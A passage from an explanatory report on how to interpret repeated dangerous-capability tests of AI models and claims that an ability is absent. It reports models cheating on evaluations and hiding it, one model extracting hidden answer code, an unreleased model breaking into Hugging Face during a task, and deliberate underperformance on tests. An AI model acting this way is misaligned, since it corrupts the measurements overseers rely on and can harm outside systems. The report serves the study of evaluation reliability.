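Checking the results repeatedly is safe only if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. Suppose an evaluator uses a fixed-sample method to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. This takes 59 attempts with no successes, 93 with one, or 124 with two. Each plan on its own has a false-pass rate of at most 5%. But if the evaluator checks after 59 attempts, continues to 93 if there has been a success, and then continues to 124 if there have been two, a model whose true rate is exactly 5% has three chances to pass. Its overall probability of passing is about 9%, and more checks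 would raise it further.

*CELEUS* (2026) describes alternatives, called anytime-valid methods, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. They usually give a somewhat wider bound than a fixed-sample test with the same number of attempts. An evaluator who has already looked at the results without such a method can still run a fresh test, with its length fixed in advance, and base the claim on that test alone.

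AISI has released optstop, a package by Pilditch that stops testing each question or group of questions once the estimated success rate is precise enough. In nine trials it cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97% and hardly changed the scores. Because stopping early could miss rare successes, the software treats its margin of uncertainty as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that testing continues for longer. Pilditch tested this safeguard separately, but none of the nine trials involved a rate that low, so they don't show how much optstop would shorten a test for a nearly absent ability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also cautions that the reduction in testing from sequential methods depends on difficulty.

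### Zeros that developers have published

In October 2026, Singh, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, published a small audit of how developers report such results. For each of eight developers, Singh looked for the earliest document since January 2025 that reported a zero or near-zero result, preferring documents that gave a count. Three developers gave one. The last column below applies the formula for the upper bound:

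| Developer and model | Reported result | What the count can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs on one task | A success rate above 26% on that task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks, scored by pass@30 | That it could solve more than 53% of similar tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | That it could solve more than 21% of similar challenges |

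The last two figures are for success within the attempts allowed, and they assume the tasks are a random sample of their kind. The evidence is stronger for any one of Anthropic's four tasks. If the model made 30 attempts at that task, the upper bound on its success rate per attempt is 9.5%.

Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no number of attempts or tasks in the claims that Singh selected. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini, but without a count, readers can't tell whether this means no cases or a small number rounded down. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. The audit covers one claim per developer, so it does not show how common such omissions are, and a developer may have given the number elsewhere. The audited models are also well behind current ones.

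Other reviews have found similar problems. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents found only one harm rate reported with both an exact number of cases and an exact total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them. A developer could fix much of this with one sentence giving the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the number of successes and the resulting bound.

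### Successes that are not genuine

Repeated testing also increases the risk of wrongly concluding that a model has an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. This holds only if the model did the task as intended. A model may instead find the answer online, alter the software that grades it, or exploit some other fault in the test.

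In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman explain that tests of agents are especially vulnerable to cheating. An agent that can write and run code, or use the internet, has many more ways to pass that the test's designers did not foresee.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its security tests without being prompted. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures include attempts that failed, and they are minimums because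 the language model AISI used to search the records may have missed some.

AISI's staff read run records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. Checks that took less work were unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

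How evaluators score cheating can change a result completely. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

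| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as failure can produce a false negative, since the model might have completed the task without cheating. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR instead used the general trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

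Evaluators should therefore treat a run with cheating as unfinished, close the loophole, and run the task again. The original run may still be evidence of a different ability. For example, a model that breaks into the grading software instead of solving the puzzle has shown some hacking skill.

False successes matter most in the large tests that a claim of absence requires. If 1% of runs end in undetected cheating, a test with 299 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one false success. An evaluator who accepted it would wrongly report that the model has the ability. Since a test for a rare ability produces few successes, evaluators can read the full record of each one.

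An impossible task can show how often the grader wrongly passes an attempt, because every pass must be false. AISI once set such a task because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Evaluators should therefore carefully isolate any impossible task they set on purpose.

An evaluator who sees a single success that looks genuine may want to reproduce it before reporting it. But if the true success rate is 1%, ten more attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so ten failures are hardly evidence against the original success. The evaluator would need 299 more attempts for a 95% chance of seeing another success. It is quicker to check the original run step by step and confirm that what it produced, such as an attack program, still works outside the test.

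## When developers and regulators run tests again

However many attempts an evaluator makes, a negative result applies to one checkpoint with one set of tools, and both may be out of date within weeks. Some developers therefore commit in advance to re-test triggers, which are conditions, such as added training or elapsed time, that oblige an evaluator to test again.

### Triggers based on computation and time

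Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, combined two kinds of trigger. Anthropic ran a full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities if either of these had happened since the last one:

- The model's effective compute had risen at least fourfold.
- Six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method produces a model that does as well on the relevant tasks as the old method would have with four times the calculation, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer spent no more on computing.

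Anthropic's two triggers for repeating tests, growth in effective compute and elapsed time, each cover a gap in the other. The company measured effective compute on the pretrained model, so the measure missed any improvement from a new prompt or scaffold. It used months to account for those improvements because it had no better way to measure them. But elapsed time alone doesn't reflect how fast training is going.

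The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an example that helps to compare the two. In the example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and doubling the rate of progress makes it grow 81-fold. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln g years

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes 7.6 months to reach the fourfold trigger, so the six-month trigger comes first, when effective compute has risen threefold. If it grows 81-fold a year, it reaches the fourfold trigger in 3.8 months. A developer that tested only every six months would then let effective compute grow ninefold between tests.

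Developers can also tie repeat tests to particular events. Testing before each release covers the versions outsiders will use, but a model used only by the company's own staff may go untested for months. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can retest when new tools appear, but only if they know about them, and users often build their own scaffolds after release. An incident can reveal an ability that no test has shown, but by then harm may already have occurred.

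### How Anthropic's triggers have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set an interval of three months between rounds of tests. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation. Some of its other tests had left out basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. The company found that the short interval led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

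The 2025 policy also set a minimum for elicitation. Anthropic had to test versions of the model without safety training, and fine-tune them at least to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompts. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

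Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no fixed compute trigger. The company instead promises to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Two events call for an extra analysis in between:

- Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
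- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

These duties require Anthropic to publish an analysis, not to run particular tests. The Risk Reports must include evidence from capability evaluations, but the policy no longer sets a minimum for elicitation. Both events also depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous, which the company may not be able to judge without testing the model well. If a quick test misses an ability, the company doesn't have to run a better one before the next Risk Report.

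Smaller changes can wait longer. Each Risk Report covers models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could therefore go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, although a system card would normally accompany its release.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. The officer also makes judgement calls about how the policy applies, which would include whether an event has triggered an extra analysis. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

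According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive would make it easier for the company to accept weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Williams and Freund expect the Risk Reports to make Anthropic more transparent, but they object that the company still largely reports on itself.

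### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to the development and deployment of models. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often and with less additional training than before. This is also a reason not to rely on the amount of training compute to trigger new tests. The company uses quick automated tests to keep up with frequent releases, and occasionally runs slower, deeper ones to check that the quick tests are still valid. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

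Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version describes early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the thresholds.

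Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, run lighter tests at points they define themselves, for example by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or the tools available to the model. They also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with an exception for unchanged models. Williams and Freund note that California's law SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. But a developer can meet a reporting deadline with old test results, without running a new test.

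| Policy | What leads to new tests or a new analysis | Required elicitation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of new elicitation methods | Basic fine-tuning, no safety training, and a realistic attacker's methods | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or dangerous model | No stated minimum | The same two, joined in some cases by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
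| OpenAI, 2025 | Development and deployment of new models | Enough to measure the full extent of the model's abilities | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| EU code, 2025 | Points that the developer defines, and a report every six months | Enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |

### Margins for later improvement

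A test also has to allow for improvements made before the next test. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model's effective compute should be able to grow sixfold before the model reached a dangerous threshold. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, a margin of 1.5 times remains. But if effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the buffer would last only 4.9 months, and a test every six months would come too late.

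In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the figure from the policy in October 2024 because evaluators could not yet confidently predict the right size. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but this is less reassuring for a single dangerous skill, which can appear suddenly.

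Anthropic's 2025 policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. The company had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in methods that a moderately resourced group could use. If the model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Under the EU code, developers should leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements and weak elicitation. OpenAI addresses the narrower problem of a model holding back during tests. Its framework proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes this, or else assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's possible score.

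### How frequency and sensitivity affect the delay

Testing more often is not always the best way to notice a dangerous ability sooner. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a simple model that places dangerous abilities on a single scale from mild to severe. Evaluators estimate the level a system has reached by the most severe ability they have found in any test.

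The model describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere above a dangerous threshold y*, the chance that the tests show that the system has crossed it is

1 − e^(−k × (y − y*))

With k = 0.5, the tests detect a system one unit above the threshold 39% of the time and a system three units above it 78% of the time. With k = 0.1, the figures are 10% and 26%.

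The formula has no term for how often evaluators test, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the system gains one unit a month and crosses the threshold just after a round of tests. The average delay before anyone notices, in months, is then:

| Sensitivity | Months between rounds | Delay with new tests each round | Delay with the same tests each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
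| 0.5 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

The column for new tests treats each round as an independent chance to notice the ability. With T months between rounds, the delay is

T × (1 + e^(−kT) + e^(−3kT) + e^(−6kT) + …)

The column for repeated tests assumes that a test which misses the ability once will miss it every time. Evaluators then notice the crossing only when the system becomes capable enough to pass a more severe test in the set, and the delay is

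T / (1 − e^(−kT))

Rerunning insensitive tests every month instead of every six months shortens the delay in detecting an ability by less than three months. Sensitive tests run every six months do better than insensitive tests on either schedule.

The example gives some support to Anthropic's decision to test less often and more thoroughly. If the old tests had a sensitivity of 0.1, testing every six months instead of every three would lengthen the delay unless the tests also improved. To keep the delay the same, the sensitivity would have to rise to about 0.28 if each round used new tests, but only to about 0.12 if each round used the same tests.

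Changing the test schedule cannot make up for a gap in what the tests can detect. If no test can detect ability in the first four units above the threshold, nobody will notice the crossing for at least four months, even with daily testing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

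The model places abilities on a single scale, but a real system can be good at hacking and poor at biology. The model also assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, whereas real systems sometimes pass by cheating. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a test's sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately, so the months in the table illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast.

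### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how little can be concluded from two scores. The April 2026 version succeeded on The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint tested in May succeeded in six of ten.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which adds some evidence of improvement. If AISI also made ten attempts with the older checkpoint in April, and the two were equally good, all three successes would have come from the newer one about 11% of the time. Improvement on both simulations makes chance a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

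Even a real improvement can be attributed to the new weights only if the prompt, scaffold, budget and grading stayed the same. The cleanest check is to run the old checkpoint again in the new set-up. If the old checkpoint scored 30% in April and 50% in the May set-up, and the new checkpoint scored 60% in that same set-up, only 10 points of the 30-point gain would come from the new weights.

AISI also cannot tell from the two scores which part of the training made the difference, or when the ability appeared. A checkpoint may be able to complete an attack weeks before anyone tests it. But AISI can report, without comparing the checkpoints, that a version of the model that existed in May could sometimes complete both attacks, and that may be enough for a decision about safeguards.

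A trigger of three or six months would not have required the May test. Anthropic's current policy might not have required a new analysis either, because version 3.0 removed its references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund point out. A higher hacking score requires an extra analysis only if it leads Anthropic to judge that the model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks of the kinds the policy covers.

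A second round of tests can also change a verdict without any change in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept testing because its first result was inconclusive. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level, citing further evaluations and other evidence. The new verdict does not show that Astra became better at hacking between the two reports.

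### What repeated testing costs

Automated tests are fairly cheap. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, making 299 attempts at each task would cost about $3,000 for one task or $60,000 for 20. A large developer could afford this several times a year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests by human experts take longer, as do studies that measure how much a model helps people, but both give better evidence about real risks.

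Developers can save effort by starting with part of a benchmark and running the rest only if the model scores close to a level of concern. They can also compare a new model with an older one they have already tested in depth. Both shortcuts can miss an improvement in a single dangerous skill.

Testing also takes time, and the model may change during it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment and reach a decision within about a month of a trigger. In that month, effective compute would grow by about 20% if training continued at the ninefold annual rate from the earlier example, and by about 44% at the 81-fold rate. The developer can pause training, test the newest checkpoint briefly before deciding, or set a margin large enough to cover the growth.

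The most serious drawback of repeating a test is that the test can cause harm. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that internal development and testing become riskier as models become more capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. The company then isolated such work more strictly and temporarily slowed its testing. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026.

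The risk that a model will reach a system outside the test grows with the number of runs. Suppose each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an escape. A series of 299 runs then has about a 3% chance of at least one escape, and ten such series together have about a 26% chance. Evaluators can do fewer dangerous runs by starting with tests that need no network access and moving to realistic attacks only when the results justify it.

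If a developer pauses testing but continues to train the model or give it new tools, the model may improve, and the last negative result becomes less reliable every month. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have required a developer to apply the stronger safeguards if it could not safely repeat the test and had no other strong evidence that the model was still well below the threshold.

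## From failed tests to the conclusion that an ability is absent

A developer whose model has failed every test still needs an argument that those failures show the model lacks the ability. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write out this kind of argument as a safety case, which explains why a system's risk is acceptable and gives the evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version called an inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. AISI points out that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument.

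The argument has six premises:

1. The test tasks stand for the ability, or are easier steps that it requires.
2. The evaluators tested the system in the state in which people will use it.
3. Their elicitation was at least as good as a user's would be.
4. The runs were long and numerous enough to detect the ability at the rate that matters.
5. The system was trying.
6. Nothing relevant will change while people rely on the conclusion.

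If the six premises are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. For a 95% chance that all six are true, each would need to be about 99% likely. If any premise is false, the failed tests no longer support the conclusion, though it may still be true.

### Whether the tasks stand for the ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Their example scenario specifies an attacker, a method and a target: a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer uses capture-the-flag exercises in place of the real attack. The model fails the safety test if it raises this person's performance to the level of a security apprentice. Developers should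 evaluate at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that failing an exercise shows a model can't do the real task only if an attacker would have to succeed at the exercise to succeed at the real task. A model that cannot find flaws in software might still write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

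The developer can respond by limiting the claim to the routes it tested and asking outside experts to review the tasks and look for other routes. It then needs a separate claim for each plausible route. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing in advance may be impossible for attacks unlike any seen before, and rely on monitoring after release for those.

### Whether the evaluators tested the right system

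Evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint, or a copy without refusal training. The second premise can still be true, because it requires only that the tested version be at least as good at the task as the released one. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If the tested version does worse, its failures are weak evidence about the released model.

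*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for a model that runs only on the developer's servers therefore does not cover the same weights once anyone can download them. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, so the developer has to anticipate more in that model's safety case.

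### Whether users could get more out of the system

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's limit. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which did better on the memory-error tests once Glazunov and Brand gave it better tools. A few evaluators working for a few weeks may also miss abilities that the much larger number of users find after release.

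When the danger is misuse by people, however, evaluators only have to do better than the attackers. The developer can help by giving evaluators models without safety training and letting them fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss something. They also warn that evaluators lose much of their advantage if someone steals the weights.

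To account for the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the gains diminish, and watch public leaderboards for methods they have missed. A state might still have a better private collection of security flaws to train on, so Goemans and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold cautiously enough that a model below it would not become dangerous after a moderate improvement following release.

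How much elicitation an evaluation needs depends on who will use the system. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might give such a hint without noticing, while a novice would not know what to suggest. The low scores are therefore better evidence about what a novice could get from these agents than about what an expert could. This evidence is limited because each agent made only one run per task and a hint can supply the hardest part of a decision.

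### Whether the test could detect a rare success

The success rate that matters may be too low for any practical test to rule out. If attackers will make 1,000 attempts, and even a 10% chance of at least one success is too high, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test attempts without a success.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid this by splitting the task. If an attack requires two steps in order, then

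chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second once the first is done

Evaluators test the first step from the beginning, and the second from a point where they have already completed the first for the model. If the model fails all 368 attempts at each step, evaluators can be at least 95% confident that both success rates are below 1%. The success rate for the whole attack is then below 0.01%, which takes 736 attempts to establish instead of 30,000.

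When the model completes the first step by itself, it may have found an unusually good approach that would also help with the second step. This shortcut misses that advantage because it starts the model from a prepared position. The calculation also fails if the model can skip one of the steps.

### Whether the system was trying

Models can deliberately underperform on tests, and this may be harder to see in the record of a run than a refusal or an early stop.

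Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on fine-tuning with good examples. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody can write examples of an ability that exceeds human ability. Experts can supply good examples for known kinds of attack, so relying on such examples is easier to defend in a case about human misuse than in one about an AI system acting on its own.

### Whether anything will change

A claim that an AI system lacks an ability will eventually become unreliable if it has no end date, even if it was correct at first, because something relevant will change. For example, a researcher from the biology trial discussed below, writing for METR (2026), notes that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

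The developer can give the claim an expiry date and list the changes that would end it sooner, much like re-test triggers. Goemans and colleagues also ask for written procedures for revising the safety case when threats change and for taking the system offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could occur before anyone notices it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

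### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. Besides the limits of elicitation, they point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while attempting it. An AI system acting on its own might also use abilities that no evaluator had discovered.

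Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can set an upper bound on p(w, B) for every set of conditions B that anyone might devise. Goemans and colleagues defend a narrower claim. Their template needs an upper bound only for conditions that a stated attacker could create in a stated setting, and only until the developer revises the case. Failed tests can support that bound if the six premises hold.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which is largely what the template from Goemans and colleagues does. The two groups disagree about what to do when the justification is incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development, at least for high-risk systems. Goemans and colleagues say that their template does not guarantee safety, but they expect even an imperfect case to make the developer's reasoning more rigorous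 and to show where people disagree.

Barnett and Thiergart seem too pessimistic about tests with a known detection rate, because evaluators can use a likelihood ratio to calculate how much a failure lowers the odds that the model has the ability. Their objection is much stronger when the model is more capable than any used to measure the detection rate, because nobody knows whether the test works as well on such a model.

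Outside review is also important. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model could not covertly pursue goals of its own. They found new problems that affected the argument's scope, and they warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and conflicts of interest.

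### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represent stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

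Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. However, for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

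The nine completions provide little evidence by themselves. If AI made no difference, exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group about 25% of the time. If AI doubled the odds of completing the tasks, this would happen about 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the odds at about 5 to 2 against a doubling.

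Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

### What the trial shows about current models

This trial does not show that the models available in late 2026 fail to help novices with such work, mainly because it tested other models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial.

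Later evidence suggests that the change of models matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis covers a step in which participants chose pieces of DNA to join, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Many had also requested wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method, which left 29 with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded.

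Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models may explain part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The success rate of 12 in 29 probably overstates how well the others would have done with a correct plan, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better answers to old questions are weaker evidence than a new trial, but they are enough to cast doubt on any conclusion about current models that is based on the 2025 failures.

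Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains on biology benchmarks are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. This is another reason to suspect that something relevant may have changed since the trial.

It is also doubtful that the trial fully elicited the models' abilities. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. METR notes that people may take a long time to learn to use a model well, so the trial may have underestimated what a determined user could achieve.

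The trial had too few people to rule out a moderate benefit even from the 2025 models. Low effort is less of a concern because participants received a bonus for completing the work, though an attacker might be more determined. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous answers, were switched off.

The main strength of Hong and colleagues' trial is its choice of tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, but Hong and colleagues tested practical work, which is closer to the danger at issue. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder. Failure in the trial is therefore stronger evidence that novices would fail at a real project, though it is weak evidence about teams of experts.

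The trial therefore supports the claim that, for novices with brief training and eight weeks to work, mid-2025 models probably raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of no more than about 2.6. It does not show whether current models help more.

### When to stop re-testing

A critic can always ask for one more test with a better prompt or a longer run. If evaluators had to run every possible test before concluding that an ability is absent, they could never reach that conclusion. They can instead decide in advance when to stop testing, based on how serious each possible mistake would be.

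A further round of testing is worthwhile if

P × d × M > c

where P is the current chance that the model has the ability, d is the chance that the new round would reveal it, M is the harm avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the round, including any delay. Take a model with a 10% chance of having the ability. Each round would reveal it half the time and costs 1 unit, and missing it would cost 100. The expected benefit of the first round is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units. As rounds fail, P falls, and the expected benefit drops to 2.6, 1.4 and then 0.7. The evaluators should therefore stop after three failed rounds, when the remaining chance is about 1.4%. If missing the ability would cost 1,000 units, they should stop after six.

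The calculation assumes each round has a fresh chance of finding the ability. If the evaluators only repeat a test that cannot reveal it, d is close to zero and they should change the method. The model may still be unsafe to release after testing stops. A 1.4% chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 1.4 units, which the developer has to compare with the cost of adding safeguards.

Evaluators have to estimate these numbers, and people will disagree about them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anyone who accepts that forecast should give a high estimate of the harm from missing such an ability. A needless delay also does harm, because researchers and other legitimate users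 have to wait.

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the developer can correct it. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This is reasonable if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs stronger evidence beforehand.

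Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for a developer to stop testing as soon as the results look good, or for a critic to keep raising the standard. New evidence can still justify revisiting the conclusion. If the planned tests end without enough evidence either way, the evaluators should report an inconclusive result.

### How to word a claim of absence

A justified claim names the system, the test conditions, the success rate it rules out, the confidence level and the expiry date. It should also list what it does not cover. For an invented model, it could read:

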